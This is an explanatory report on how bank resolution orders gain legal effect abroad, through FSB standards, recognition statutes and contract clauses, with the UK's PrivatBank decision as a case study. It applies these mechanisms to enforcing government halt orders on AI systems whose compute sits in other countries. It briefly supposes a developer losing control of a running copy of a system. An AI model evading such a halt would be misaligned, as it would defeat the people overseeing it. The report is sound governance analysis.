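# Cross-border recognition of bank resolution actions as a template for AI halt orders

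## What bank resolution is and why a national order stops at the border

In bank resolution, a public body called the resolution authority takes over a failing bank and keeps its essential functions running, outside ordinary insolvency. Britain's resolution authority is the Bank of England, and the EU has the Single Resolution Board. Most resolution regimes were created after the financial crisis of 2007–09.

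A resolution authority gets its powers from its own country's law, but a big bank owes money and holds property all over the world. Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, described banks as "global in life, but national in death" (quoted in Guo 2020, *Recognition of foreign bank resolution actions*). Since 2011 governments have tried to close this gap between national powers and international banks with an international standard, statutes, and clauses that banks must write into their contracts. A government that wanted to stop an AI project would face much the same problem if the project's computers were in another country.

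### Why banks do not go through ordinary insolvency

When a manufacturer fails, its creditors have to stop suing individually, and a court or an administrator handles all the claims together. That can take years. The creditors dislike the wait, but the customers can buy elsewhere.

A bank cannot survive a pause like that. According to figures Guo cites, deposits and short-term funding made up nearly 60% of the liabilities of the world's thousand largest banks in 2011, and loans made up about 40% of their assets. Depositors can demand their money immediately, but the bank cannot immediately sell a thirty-year mortgage for close to its value. A depositor who suspects that a freeze is coming therefore does best to withdraw first. The fear spreads to other banks and to other investors. When Lehman Brothers failed, money-market investors also pulled their money out. A freeze also leaves wages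 and bills unpaid, because banks run the payment system.

General insolvency law is poorly suited to failing banks because it aims to recover the most for creditors or give the debtor a second chance, not to protect financial stability. The EU and the United States exclude banks from their general insolvency statutes for such reasons, though Guo notes that China does not. A country without a special regime for failing banks has to rely on bailouts. Britain had no such regime when the financial crisis began, and its government injected £137 billion of public money, according to the Bank of England's (2023) guide to its resolution powers.

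### A weekend at Tarn Bank

Tarn Bank is an invented bank with its head office in country A. It has $100 billion of assets, funded by $80 billion of deposits, $14 billion of bonds and $6 billion of shareholders' equity. New York law governs the bonds. English law governs Tarn's swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate. Tarn also has a branch in country B, which is an office of the same company rather than a separate subsidiary. A's resolution authority is the home authority, the one where the failing bank is based. B's is a host authority, one in another country where the bank has business or assets.

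One Thursday Tarn discloses that $9 billion of its loans are worthless, and depositors start to leave. Under rules like Britain's, the authorities can act before the bank is insolvent, but they must first conclude that it is failing or likely to fail, that nothing else is reasonably likely to save it, and that resolution is in the public interest. On Friday evening, with the markets closed, A's authority takes control without needing consent from shareholders, creditors or managers.

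The simplest option is a sale. The authority issues an order transferring Tarn's shares, or the good part of its business, to a healthy bank, and on Monday the customers have a new bank. The Bank of England did this in March 2023 with the British subsidiary of Silicon Valley Bank. On Friday 10 March it announced that it intended to put the firm into insolvency, but several possible buyers came forward over the weekend, and on Monday it sold the firm to HSBC. If no buyer comes forward in time, the authority can move the parts worth keeping into a bridge bank, a temporary company under its control, and sell that later. It can put the rest into insolvency.

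Tarn is too big for a quick sale, which is what the Bank of England assumes when planning for firms with balance sheets above roughly £15–25 billion. So A uses bail-in, which means writing down a failing bank's debts, or converting them into shares, so that creditors bear the losses. The $9 billion loss wipes out the $6 billion of equity and leaves a $3 billion shortfall. The authority cancels $3 billion of bonds to cover the shortfall and converts another $6 billion into new shares. Tarn now has assets of $91 billion against deposits of $80 billion, bonds of $5 billion and equity of $6 billion, and it can open on Monday. A real bail-in is messier, since valuers may need months to settle the final terms, and a creditor who does worse than in an insolvency has a right to compensation.

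The swaps need a different order. Swap contracts commonly include an early termination right, which lets a counterparty end the contract and settle it at once when the other side gets into trouble. If all of Tarn's counterparties used this right on Sunday night, Tarn could owe them more cash than it has available, and it would lose the contracts that protect it against moves in interest rates. A's authority therefore imposes a temporary stay, which suspends early termination rights, usually for no more than two business days. The two-day figure appears in the international standard, *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024), from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities.

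The stay gives the authority time to act, and counterparties' rights when it ends depend on what the authority has done. Under the British rules, counterparties must continue with their contracts if the authority has bailed the bank in or moved those contracts to a solvent buyer, provided that the bank or the buyer meets its obligations. A counterparty whose swap was left in what remains of the failed bank may terminate it.

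### Which of A's orders bind whom

If no other country has passed a law about foreign resolutions and Tarn's contracts don't cover them, A's orders have the following effect.

| Who | What A orders | Governing law or location | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Cancellation of their shares | Law of A | The order binds them, wherever they live |
| Depositors in A | Transfer of accounts, if A finds a buyer | Law of A | The order binds them |
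| Bondholders | Bail-in | New York law | The order binds them in A's courts; a New York court may disregard it |
| Swap counterparties | Temporary stay | English law | The order binds them in A's courts; an English court may disregard it |
| Branch in B | Transfer of its property | Property in B | A needs the help of B's authority or courts |

Lehmann (2016), in *Bail-in and Private International Law*, points out that the law of the bank's own country governs its shares, so a bail-in of shareholders works across borders just as it does at home. Debts are harder to bail in across borders because the parties to a contract can usually choose its law, and they may well choose a foreign one.

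A London judge hearing a dispute over one of Tarn's swaps first determines which law governs the contract. Here it is English law, so the judge must decide whether the counterparty had a right to terminate under English law. A statute of country A is not part of English law, so it doesn't affect that decision unless an English rule requires the judge to give effect to it.

English courts have long followed this rule. In *Bakhshiyeva v Sberbank of Russia* (2018), Lord Justice Henderson of the Court of Appeal traced it to an 1890 case, *Antony Gibbs*. A French company had agreed to buy copper from merchants in London, but it went into liquidation in France and refused to take delivery, arguing that the liquidation had released it. The court still made it pay damages. English law governed the contracts, so only English law could discharge them.

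The 2018 case shows how the Gibbs rule affects a modern bank. The International Bank of Azerbaijan had restructured about $3.34 billion of debt under Azeri law. Creditors holding 93.9% of the debt by value voted, nearly all in favour, and the Azeri court's approval made the plan binding on all creditors. Sberbank, which had lent the bank $20 million under English law, and a group of Franklin Templeton funds, which held notes under English law, had not voted. The bank's representative asked the English courts to block their claims indefinitely. The High Court refused, and Dechert's *English Court of Appeal Refuses to Give Effect to Foreign Restructuring* (2018) reports that the Court of Appeal upheld the refusal.

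This was a court-supervised restructuring by creditors' vote, not a resolution, and the bank's representative did not argue that the holdouts would make the plan fail. The case is therefore good evidence of the rule, but not of how much damage it can do. The reasoning does not depend on who made the foreign order, so it would seem to apply to a resolution authority's weekend order too, unless a statute provided otherwise.

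New York is harder to predict. Mondaq's *Compromising English Law Debts* quotes a US bankruptcy court as saying that England is free to keep the Gibbs rule, but that an American court need not follow it when deciding whether to enforce a foreign court's decision. That remark concerned court decisions, but A's bail-in is an administrative body's order, so Tarn's lawyers could not confidently tell A's authority how a New York judge would rule.

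The uncertainty matters because Tarn's solvency depends on how much of its debt stays cancelled. If holders of a third of its bonds sue for the full amount and win, Tarn owes $3 billion more and loses half of its new equity. If all the holders win, it owes $94 billion against assets of $91 billion and is insolvent again.

They would still have to collect. If everything Tarn owned were in A, a foreign judgment would be worth little, because A's courts would apply A's statute. The danger arises when foreign law governs the contract, a foreign court hears the case and Tarn has property within that court's reach. The Financial Markets Law Committee, a London body that looks for legal uncertainty in wholesale markets, warned in *Recovery and Resolution* (2014) that the home country's rules on termination rights in swaps and similar contracts "may have no effect whatsoever" in that situation.

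The branch is part of the same company as the head office, and normally A's authority would deal with it. But the building and the local accounts are in B, and A's officials cannot take them or stop a court in B from seizing them for local creditors. B's authority can help, or it can act independently. The Bank of England, with the Treasury's consent, may refuse to support a foreign resolution and take its own action over a British branch, for instance if the foreign plan would harm financial stability in Britain.

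### Recognition by statute or by contract

One remedy is statutory recognition, in which the host country passes a law that gives a foreign resolution action legal effect there. If Parliament has passed such a law and A's stay meets its conditions, the judge in London still applies English law to the swaps, but English law now includes the stay. The stay then binds every counterparty, including those who would never have agreed to it. The Financial Markets Law Committee thought that harmonised statutes would give the greatest legal certainty, but accepted that they take a long time to write and pass. A host government will also probably want to keep some grounds for refusal, as Britain has, so A cannot be quite sure before the weekend that the stay will be recognised.

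The other remedy, a contractual recognition clause, needs no legislation. Under such a clause, a party agrees in advance to be bound by a named authority's resolution powers. If Tarn's swaps contain one, the judge in London looks at the contract, as in the Azerbaijani case, and finds the counterparty's promise to accept A's stay. The choice of English law, previously an obstacle, now helps A. But the clause binds only those who sign it, and signing means giving up a valuable right, so someone may have to compel parties to sign. The FSB's *Principles for Cross-border Effectiveness of Resolution Actions* (2015) support both remedies, with clauses serving as a stopgap until statutes are in place and as a supplement afterwards.

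### The same gap for an AI halt order

A halt order is a government order to stop training, running or providing an AI system. The developer is the obvious recipient, but it may train and run its systems on chips, servers or data centres rented from another company, called a compute provider.

Suppose an AI developer is based in country A, the servers running its system are in country B, and its compute provider is based in country C. If A's government orders a halt and the developer obeys, it shuts the system down from its own offices and the borders hardly matter. But if the developer refuses, or has lost control of a copy of the system, A needs the provider to close the account or switch off the machines. The provider has a contract to supply computing power, possibly under the law of a fourth jurisdiction. If it cuts off a customer because a foreign government told it to, it may owe damages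 for breach of contract. A's order alone does not make it illegal under the law of B or C to keep supplying the customer.

A stay obliges counterparties to go on with a contract, whereas a halt order would oblige the provider to stop performing one. A legal obstacle could also make the AI case harder. In *Valeriy Ernestovich Drelle v Servis-Terminal LLC* (2026), the UK Supreme Court held that a Russian judgment for 2 billion roubles against a company's former director could count as a debt in England before any English court had recognised it. The court contrasted a judgment about a private right, which involves no exercise of sovereign power, with another country's penal and revenue laws, which English courts have no jurisdiction to enforce. The case did not concern AI, but a halt order looks far more like an exercise of sovereign power than like a private debt, and an English judge might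 well decline to enforce a foreign one for that reason.

A contractual promise, by contrast, creates a private right. In principle, compute and cloud providers and their customers could agree in their contracts to honour a named government's halt order, much as Tarn's counterparties might agree to honour a stay. Whether that would work is uncertain, and the banking cases are the closest thing to a test. The questions are whether a statute or a contract clause made foreign courts and counterparties comply when a home authority's order had to take effect abroad, and what led legislatures to pass the statute or parties to sign the clause.

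## The Financial Stability Board's Key Attributes and its 2015 principles on cross-border effect

Governments agreed on both remedies, recognition by statute and recognition by contract, at the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The work began with the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008. Lehman was the last systemically important firm that governments let fail in that crisis. They supported every other such firm at risk with public capital, guarantees or exceptional central bank loans. The FSB's consultation paper *Effective Resolution of Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2011) attributed much of this to missing legal powers. Many countries had entered the crisis without a proper resolution regime, and where good tools existed, they did not cover a bank's foreign business. G20 leaders asked the FSB for a better approach at their summits in Pittsburgh, Toronto and Seoul.

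The FSB published a draft of the Key Attributes in July 2011 and gave the public about six weeks to comment. It adopted the twelve attributes that October, and the G20 leaders endorsed them at Cannes in November as "a new international standard for resolution regimes". The FSB has since added guidance in annexes, most recently in 2024, but the wording of the twelve attributes has not changed since 2011.

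The 2011 draft of the Key Attributes listed the absence of mutual recognition among the obstacles to resolving an international bank, and that obstacle remained after the standard was adopted. At St Petersburg in 2013, the G20 leaders asked for proposals to make cross-border resolution more legally certain (FSB, 2014). The FSB published its proposals for comment in September 2014 and the final *Principles for Cross-border Effectiveness of Resolution Actions* on 3 November 2015.

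### A standard that binds nobody

The FSB cannot compel any country to act. The Key Attributes include a notice that the FSB's activities and decisions "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations". So if A's authority bails in Tarn's bonds and a holder sues in New York, Tarn's lawyers gain little by citing the Key Attributes and need an American statute or a term in the bonds to rely on.

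Guo found no treaty that deals specifically with cross-border bank resolution, and the 2019 Hague convention on recognising foreign judgments expressly excludes the resolution of financial institutions. Governments like non-binding standards in finance because they can agree on them without a long treaty negotiation and adapt them to their own legal systems.

Guo explains compliance mostly by self-interest. A government that does not want to pay for the next bank failure has a good reason to create resolution powers at home, but less reason to recognise another country's. Much of the benefit of recognition may go to a foreign bank, while local creditors or local financial stability may suffer. That would explain why countries have been quicker to build domestic regimes than to recognise foreign orders.

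The FSB has ways to apply pressure. It planned from the start for the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank to assess countries against the Key Attributes as part of their regular reviews of financial systems. The FSB's 2013 *Financial Stability Board Consultative Document*, on a method for these assessments, counts recognition of foreign measures as part of a compliant regime. FSB members also review one another. According to the trade publication Finadium, a 2019 review of resolution planning recommended that jurisdictions with no planning framework report by June 2020 on the steps they had taken or planned to address this.

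The largest banks also undergo a resolvability assessment, now every two years, in which the home authority judges whether it could resolve the bank and discusses the obstacles with the main host authorities. The FSB had planned a Peer Review Council to receive reports on such matters, but launched this process instead. After the first round, Elke König, who chaired both the EU's Single Resolution Board and the FSB's resolution group, conceded in a press release (FSB, 2015) that the authorities could not yet call these firms "truly resolvable".

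That is a fairly candid admission for a process in which each home authority grades its own preparations.

### Stays and compensation

Key Attribute 4.2 sets out the basic rule that a bank's entry into resolution should not by itself let a counterparty end a contract or demand early payment, provided that the bank keeps performing its obligations. Key Attribute 4.3 provides the two-day stay as a fallback for termination rights that survive this rule.

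The suspension covers only rights that arise because of the resolution. If Tarn owes a counterparty collateral on Monday and does not deliver it, the counterparty can terminate on Monday, whether or not a stay is in force. A stay may start automatically or by the authority's decision, but the law must make clear when it begins and ends. These limits probably make the stay easier to accept abroad as well as at home, because a foreign legislature or counterparty accepts only a two-day delay and keeps its protection against real non-payment.

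A bail-in has no such time limit, so the Key Attributes instead protect creditors with a right to compensation, set out in Key Attribute 5.2. Suppose a liquidation would have paid Tarn's bondholders 80 cents on the dollar, but the bonds and shares they hold after the bail-in are worth 75 cents. They should receive another 5 cents on the dollar, or $700 million on the original $14 billion of bonds.

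Under Key Attribute 5.5, legislation should not provide for lawsuits that could block or reverse a measure that the resolution authority took in good faith and within its powers. A court should award money instead, so bondholders whose debt was bailed in should not get their old bonds back. By the time a court decides, depositors have kept their money in the bank and investors have traded the new shares on the assumption that the bail-in was final. The rule is not absolute, because Key Attribute 5.4 preserves remedies that a country's constitution protects.

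An AI halt order is easier to reverse than a bank resolution. If a court later finds the order unlawful, the compute provider can usually switch the machines back on, and the developer will have lost mostly time. For a government, a court suspending the order in its first hours would be a greater risk than a later ruling against it.

### What the host country keeps

Key Attribute 7.1 calls for a legal mandate that strongly encourages each authority to seek a cooperative solution with its foreign counterparts. The provisions that follow leave the host authority considerable freedom to refuse one.

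Key Attribute 7.2 rules out automatic reactions to another country's intervention. B's law should not, for instance, put Tarn's branch into liquidation the moment A's authority intervenes. But B may still decide to act alone if international cooperation has failed and it must do so to protect its own stability.

Under Key Attribute 7.3, B's authority should have resolution powers over the branch and be able to use them to support A, for example by ordering the transfer of the branch's property to a bridge bank that A has set up. In exceptional cases, it may use them on its own initiative if A does nothing or takes too little account of B's financial stability, but it should notify and consult A first. A separate provision protects B's officials from liability for acting in good faith to support a foreign resolution.

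Recognition itself comes in Key Attribute 7.5. Countries should have "transparent and expedited processes" for giving effect to foreign resolution measures, and they can do so in two ways:

- **Recognition.** B accepts A's measure, so that A's own stay has effect in B.
- **Support.** B's authority takes a matching measure of its own, such as a stay under B's law.

The result is different for A because support depends on another authority making a fresh decision, under another statute, during the same weekend, though a counterparty may see no difference on Monday morning. The process should be expedited, but the text sets no deadline.

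Either form of help depends on the home country's proceeding treating creditors equitably. National laws should also not discriminate against creditors based on their nationality or where their claims are located or payable (Key Attribute 7.4). If A rescued its own depositors in full and left those at the branch in B with losses, B would have good grounds to refuse help.

In *Cross-Border Recognition of Resolution Actions* (2014), Eitel, Gladin and two colleagues at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell contrast this approach with ring-fencing, in which a host country keeps a foreign bank's local assets. They observe that ring-fencing had become more common after the crisis. A host that keeps the assets at least knows what its local creditors can claim against. Under this approach, the host gives up that certainty for a promise of fair treatment from A, and the Key Attributes offer it no way to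 enforce the promise.

### Crisis management groups

The FSB addresses this distrust by having the authorities plan together before a crisis. It keeps a list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could harm the world financial system. Under Key Attribute 8, the home authority and key host authorities of each G-SIB should maintain a crisis management group that brings together supervisors, central banks, resolution authorities, finance ministries and the bodies that run guarantee schemes.

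Key Attribute 9 also calls for a written cooperation agreement for each such bank. The authorities use it to settle their roles, what information they will share and on what legal basis, and how they would carry out a bail-in or set up a bridge bank across borders. The home authority agrees to inform and consult the hosts before taking any significant action, and the hosts agree to do the same before acting on their own. Senior officials should meet at least once a year to review the strategy. The existence of an agreement should be public, but its contents can stay confidential.

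These agreements are not binding, as Guo points out, so B can sign one and still act independently. They are useful because B's officials have seen the plan, know the people behind it and have had time to object. In a crisis that has to be resolved within days, this may matter more than a formal duty to cooperate. *Making Resolution Robust* (2012), from the large banks' own association, the Institute of International Finance, treated the groups and bilateral agreements as a good first step and an international convention as a possible final goal.

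The groups are also small. B would have a seat only if the branch were material to Tarn's resolution, even if Tarn were one of the largest banks in B. The FSB issued guidance for hosts in that position in 2015, alongside the cross-border principles, and later surveyed authorities on its use. The FSB's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026) reports that authorities found the guidance mostly adequate, but few hosts had used its procedure for assessing how much a foreign bank mattered to their own financial system. In the bank failures of 2023, some authorities outside the groups had trouble getting timely information. However, members may speak less freely if the groups are widened.

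### What a recognition statute should contain

Key Attribute 7.5 describes a result and leaves each legislature to work out how to reach it. The FSB wrote its 2015 principles to help legislatures do this for banks with either of Tarn's problems, a branch abroad or contracts under foreign law.

The September 2014 draft listed seven elements for a legislature to consider. As Eitel and colleagues set them out, a statute should:

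1. give a domestic authority the power to put foreign measures into effect, and define what it may do;
2. lay down the process and conditions, including whether effect is automatic or a matter of discretion;
3. identify the grounds for recognition or support;
4. make equitable treatment of creditors a guiding principle;
5. allow the process to run quickly and predictably;
6. protect the officials involved, and limit lawsuits that could undo their decisions;
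7. require or encourage firms to use contract clauses that reinforce the statute or cover its gaps.

The sixth point extends the rule against reversal to the host country. Without it, a bondholder who could not overturn the bail-in in A might still challenge B's decision to recognise it.

The draft allowed refusal only if the foreign measure would harm local financial stability, contravene local public policy or have material fiscal consequences. It also advised against demanding reciprocity, under which B would recognise A's measures only if A recognised B's. Such a rule could stop B from recognising a foreign resolution even when recognition would help B. China's Enterprise Bankruptcy Law requires a treaty or reciprocity, and Guo thinks this requirement and several public policy exceptions make recognition there extremely difficult.

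Eitel and colleagues noted that the three grounds would leave regulators some discretion to refuse when recognition did not suit their country. That seems right. Financial stability is probably the widest of the three, because a large foreign bank's failure nearly always threatens some local harm and the host country judges how much.

Guo would accept stability and fiscal cost as grounds for refusal but have courts and authorities read them narrowly. Discrimination against creditors would always justify refusal, but neither a mere difference between the two countries' laws nor the parties' choice of another governing law would. A statute like this would remove the obstacle that the Gibbs rule creates for A's stay and bail-in.

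Few legislatures have gone into such detail. Guo examined the law in several jurisdictions, including the EU, the United States and China, and found that none had clear rules for every issue that recognition raises. Some governments had little interest in cooperating. Others were interested, but the international standards were too general to guide their drafting. Even where a statute exists, there is little experience of using it. Britain's has been used only once, for Ukraine's PrivatBank.

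### Why the FSB turned to contracts

In 2014 very few countries had a recognition statute, and the FSB accepted that passing more would take years. Its draft therefore proposed contract clauses for stays on financial contracts and for the bail-in of debt under foreign law, two measures it considered critical to an orderly resolution. The FSB had already used a similar technique in Key Attribute 11.7, under which banks should ensure that the contracts behind their key services cannot end because of a resolution and can pass to a bridge bank or a buyer.

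The draft referred to a protocol for stays that the derivatives trade body ISDA was then preparing, and gave five principles for bail-in. Tarn's New York bonds should contain the holder's clear agreement to accept a bail-in by A's authority, and Tarn should disclose the consequences prominently. The wording should be general, so that it cannot conflict with how A applies its statute. Tarn should get independent advice on the clause from New York lawyers. It should also have to show that a bail-in would be enforceable, partly through an independent legal opinion.

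The draft also gave banks an incentive to include the clause. Regulators require large banks to have a certain amount of debt that can absorb losses, and they could refuse to count a foreign-law bond that lacked the clause. But the rule would apply only to new debt. A thirty-year bond that Tarn had issued the year before could remain without the clause for another 29 years.

A regulator can order a bank to use a clause, but often has no authority over the fund on the other side of the contract. The draft proposed reaching such counterparties indirectly, through requirements on the banks that deal with them, and checking whether enough of them signed. A government could try the same with AI. It may have no authority over a foreign compute provider, but it could forbid domestic developers from renting from any provider that had not accepted a halt clause. Whether this would work depends on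 how much the provider values their business.

The FSB received 26 comment letters. According to its *Overview of Responses to the Public Consultation* (2015), respondents welcomed the work, and many stressed that cross-border recognition was fundamental to effective resolution. They disagreed more about how to achieve it. The IIF, writing jointly with the Global Financial Markets Association, wanted countries to recognise foreign measures directly instead of taking supporting measures of their own. It preferred statutes where possible but accepted that contracts were useful. ICI Global, which represents investment funds, wanted statutes as the permanent solution and limits on reliance on contracts. Funds are often the counterparties who would have to sign away their termination rights, which helps explain its position.

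The FSB had also asked whether contractual clauses could substitute for a statute where none existed, and whether they would add certainty once a statute was in place. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, addressed both questions in its reply. The final principles kept both roles for contractual clauses.

A clause is useful alongside a statute that leaves the host some discretion. If B's authority is slow to recognise A's stay, a counterparty that has promised to honour the stay still breaches its contract by terminating. A clause can also determine whether a power exists at all. In China and Singapore, the statutory bail-in power generally reaches senior debt, which ranks above a bank's subordinated bonds, only if that debt contains a contractual bail-in clause.

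### The position in January 2026

The FSB reported in January 2026 that most jurisdictions had aligned their resolution regimes with the Key Attributes. It planned no major changes to its standards that year, because recent experience pointed to gaps in execution more than in policy.

Cross-border bail-in is one of those gaps. The authorities had just finished the tenth round of resolvability assessments, which covered 29 G-SIBs. They were broadly satisfied with the banks' progress, but named cross-border bail-in among the challenges that some still faced. After the bank failures of 2023, including Credit Suisse's, the FSB also set up a task force on carrying out bail-ins, chaired by Jenny Traille of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

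The task force covers the operational process of a bail-in, securities law, and the recognition of resolution actions abroad. Securities law matters because a bail-in may give new shares to investors in several countries. Recognition is on the agenda more than ten years after the FSB first published proposals on it. The FSB also lists the legal recognition of transfers to a buyer or bridge bank as still needing attention.

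It is hard to tell how many countries would recognise a foreign resolution. A table in an annex to the 2025 report lists the powers of 25 jurisdictions, but the FSB based it largely on self-reporting by national authorities. The FSB also warns that having a power does not mean that a resolution will be effective. The table has eight columns, including bridge banks, bail-in and resolution planning, but none covers recognition of foreign actions. The column on stays shows whether a country's authority can impose one, but not whether the country would honour one from abroad. A country could therefore have every power in the table and still let its courts ignore Tarn's stay.

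## Britain's recognition statute and its one use, for Ukraine's PrivatBank

Britain has had a recognition statute since January 2015, when the government added sections 89H to 89J to the *Banking Act 2009* as part of implementing the EU's bank resolution directive. The Bank of England has used it once, for four loans to Ukraine's PrivatBank, and made that decision almost four years after Ukraine asked for it.

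### From notification to legal effect

English law governs Tarn Bank's swaps, so A's authority would need this statute to make its stay binding in London. The authority would begin by notifying the Bank of England of its action.

The Bank of England must first establish that this is a "third-country resolution action", meaning one taken under non-UK law to manage the failure or likely failure of a foreign bank or similar firm. The action's objectives and expected results must be "broadly comparable" to those of a British resolution, so A's law can differ from Britain's in detail. If the action fails this test, there is no duty to decide. A might still get other help from the British courts, according to *International co-ordination*, the Bank of England's guidance for foreign authorities.

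If the action passes, the Bank of England must recognise it, refuse to recognise it, or recognise part and refuse the rest. The Treasury has to approve the decision. They may refuse only if both are satisfied that at least one of five conditions holds:

1. Recognition would harm financial stability in the UK.
2. Britain needs to take its own action over the foreign bank's British branch.
3. Creditors located or payable in the UK would, for that reason, get worse treatment than similar creditors in the home country.
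4. Recognition would have material fiscal implications for the UK.
5. Recognition would breach the Human Rights Act.

This list is close to the one the FSB proposed in 2014, except that the human rights condition replaces a broader public policy exception. The Act does not require reciprocity, but under section 89J the Treasury can also block recognition by giving notice that recognition would probably breach one of Britain's international obligations.

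The Act sets no deadline for the decision. It also has no procedure for resolving disagreements between the Bank of England and the Treasury, so a request could remain undecided if the two disagree.

Once the Bank of England recognises an action, section 89I gives it the same legal effect as if someone with the proper authority had taken it under UK law. A's stay on Tarn's swaps would then have much the same effect as a British one. The Bank of England may also use its own resolution powers to support the foreign action, without first showing that the foreign bank meets the usual British conditions for resolution.

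### PrivatBank and the four loans

In December 2016 Ukraine's central bank declared PrivatBank insolvent. The authorities then cancelled 29.4 billion hryvnias ($1.1 billion) that PrivatBank owed to its shareholders and related parties, and gave these creditors new shares. The finance ministry bought all the shares for one hryvnia and put 155 billion hryvnias into the bank. These figures come from *Privatbank Eurobonds* (Paraschiy 2021), a research note from the Kyiv brokerage Concorde Capital.

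The cancelled debts included four loans from UK SPV Credit Finance, an English company set up to sell notes to international investors and lend the proceeds to PrivatBank. Ukraine classed the company as a related party, so the loans fell within the bail-in. The investors could claim only what PrivatBank paid the company, and the National Bank of Ukraine's *Notification for PrivatBank Noteholders* told them they would receive no payments.

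The loans originally totalled $595 million ($200 million, $175 million, $150 million and $70 million). PrivatBank had repaid a fifth of the largest in August 2016, which left noteholders with $555 million outstanding. Under Ukrainian law the bail-in ended these debts. But English law governed the loans, so under the Gibbs rule PrivatBank still owed the money in England unless the Bank of England recognised the bail-in.

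### Arbitration while the request was pending

The National Bank of Ukraine asked for recognition in June 2017. That November the noteholders' trustee began two arbitrations in London to recover the two senior loans, which made up $335 million of the outstanding debt.

The High Court judgment *Madison Pacific Trust Ltd v Shakoor Capital Ltd & Anor* (Zacaroli, 2020) sets out PrivatBank's two defences. The bank argued that the bail-in would discharge the loans once the Bank of England recognised it, and that fraud by two former owners made the loans unenforceable in any case. In June 2019 the tribunal accepted the fraud defence in part. It ruled that PrivatBank owed nothing on notes held for the former owners but would have to pay innocent investors unless the bail-in defence succeeded, and it postponed its decision on that defence. Zacaroli ruled in March 2020 that the trustee could accept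 money on these terms and pass it only to the investors entitled to it.

By early 2021 the trustee was asking the tribunal to stop waiting for the Bank of England. Including unpaid interest, PrivatBank potentially owed between 128% and 148% of the senior notes' face value. The notes were trading at about a third of face value, though the 2019 ruling had restricted trading in them.

Paraschiy thought the Bank of England would probably refuse, arguing that it had already had more than three years to side with Ukraine if it wanted to. Concorde had an interest in the outcome, since a later English judgment names it among the affected noteholders, but the note is a useful account of the case against recognition.

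Part of that case was that PrivatBank's direct international lenders, such as Cargill, escaped the bail-in, while noteholders who had lent through the English company lost everything. This looks unfair, but it fits the Act's third condition poorly. That condition requires creditors to be treated worse because of where they are located or are to be paid, whereas the noteholders lost out because Ukrainian law treated the English company as PrivatBank's related party.

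Paraschiy also argued that the bail-in violated the right to property and left noteholders worse off than a liquidation would have. In a liquidation they might have shared in PrivatBank's claims of more than $10 billion against its former owners. That seems to me the better argument, although it depended on winning those claims and collecting the money.

### The decision of May 2021

The Bank of England recognised the bail-in of the four English-law loans on 14 May 2021. Its order, *The PrivatBank (Recognition of Third-Country Resolution Action) Instrument 2021*, took effect at 10.23 that morning "despite any restriction arising by virtue of contract or legislation". In a written statement, the Treasury minister John Glen (2021) told Parliament that the Bank of England and the Treasury had independently found the bail-in broadly comparable to a British resolution and had found no ground to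 refuse recognition.

In September 2021 the arbitration tribunal dismissed all the claims. PrivatBank said that recognition had discharged the loans in English law with effect from December 2016, saving the bank more than $1 billion. PrivatBank was a party to the case, but the law firm Stevens & Bolton, in *Twist in the PrivatBank saga* (2025), also attributes the noteholders' defeat to recognition. The statute therefore worked as a recognition statute should, binding creditors who had fought the bail-in for years.

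The Bank of England recognised the PrivatBank bail-in without publishing its reasons. Baker (2022), in *Bank of England first bail-in recognition*, objects that such a strong power over property requires at least some explanation, and that its absence makes the next decision harder for lawyers to predict. The Act provides no appeal. Creditors could have asked a court to review whether the decision was lawful, but Paraschiy (2021), in *Bank of England recognition of Privatbank bonds bail-in cannot be challenged*, reports that nobody did so within the three-month limit. As a result, no English court has ruled on what "broadly comparable" means.

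Recognition also did not settle the dispute in Ukraine. In its news release on the decision, *PrivatBank Bail-in* (2021), the Bank of England stressed that recognition was not an endorsement and was not meant to affect challenges under Ukrainian law. One noteholder, Shakoor Capital, has since asked a Kyiv court to invalidate the agreement that carried out the bail-in. Sections 89H to 89J contain no procedure for withdrawing recognition if a home country's court later annuls the action.

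### Why it took almost four years

Ukraine waited about six months after the bail-in before asking for recognition, and the decision took another 47 months. Neither the Bank of England nor the Treasury has published an explanation.

The request is secret. The Kyiv court asked for a copy, and an English court at first ordered the Bank of England to provide one. In *The Bank Of England v Treasury Solicitor*, Cook (2025) set that order aside because British law forbids disclosing such confidential information without consent, and both the National Bank of Ukraine and PrivatBank had refused consent. Cook added that forced disclosure could make it harder for the Bank of England to deal in confidence with foreign authorities.

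The delay has some plausible causes, but none is proven. This was the first request under a new statute, and it involved allegations of fraud on a huge scale. The bail-in's legal status in Ukraine was also uncertain. Ukrinform's *Court decisions on PrivatBank slow down cooperation with international partners* reports that a Kyiv court ruled in favour of Ihor Kolomoisky, one of the former owners, in April 2019, and that the central bank complained such rulings created legal uncertainty for its work with international institutions. Brexit then changed the statute while the request was pending, and the Bank of England applied the amended version.

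There was also little need to hurry. PrivatBank had no customers or banking business in Britain, and Ukraine had already recapitalised it. PrivatBank kept the money while the tribunal waited. Recognition, when it came, applied from 2016, so the delay did the bank little harm beyond legal costs and uncertainty.

Tarn could not wait that long. Its stay would expire after two business days, so a decision in the second week would come too late to stop terminations that had already happened. The Bank of England now encourages foreign authorities to contact it before they act and to include recognition in their ordinary resolution planning. A large bank whose home authority already works with the Bank of England probably would not wait four years. With that preparation, a decision over a weekend is possible, although nobody has yet obtained a fast decision under this statute.

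The need for Treasury approval could also slow recognition. The IMF's *Select Issues in Financial Safety Net Arrangements and Financial Crisis Preparedness* (2022) found it unclear how the Treasury's involvement in decisions on individual firms would affect prompt action, including in cross-border cases. It recommended finishing the guidance on recognition and focusing the Treasury's involvement on cases that put public funds at risk.

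Delay would have the opposite effect on an AI halt order from the one it had for PrivatBank, because the compute provider could keep the system running until the host country decided. Backdating the decision would not undo what the system had done in the meantime. A statute for halt orders would need a short deadline or, better, temporary effect from the moment of notification, neither of which the Banking Act has.

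### The exception for sanctioned owners

On 16 December 2022 Britain added an exception to its Russia sanctions rules, under the heading *Disapplication of Banking Act 2009 requirement to recognise third-country resolution actions* (2022). The Bank of England no longer has to decide on a foreign resolution action if the failed bank, or anyone who owns or controls it, is subject to an asset freeze under those rules.

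The exception depends on the bank and its owners, not on the nationality of the requesting authority. A Russian bank outside the sanctions would still get a decision, but an Austrian authority resolving a sanctioned Russian bank's subsidiary in Vienna could not insist on one.

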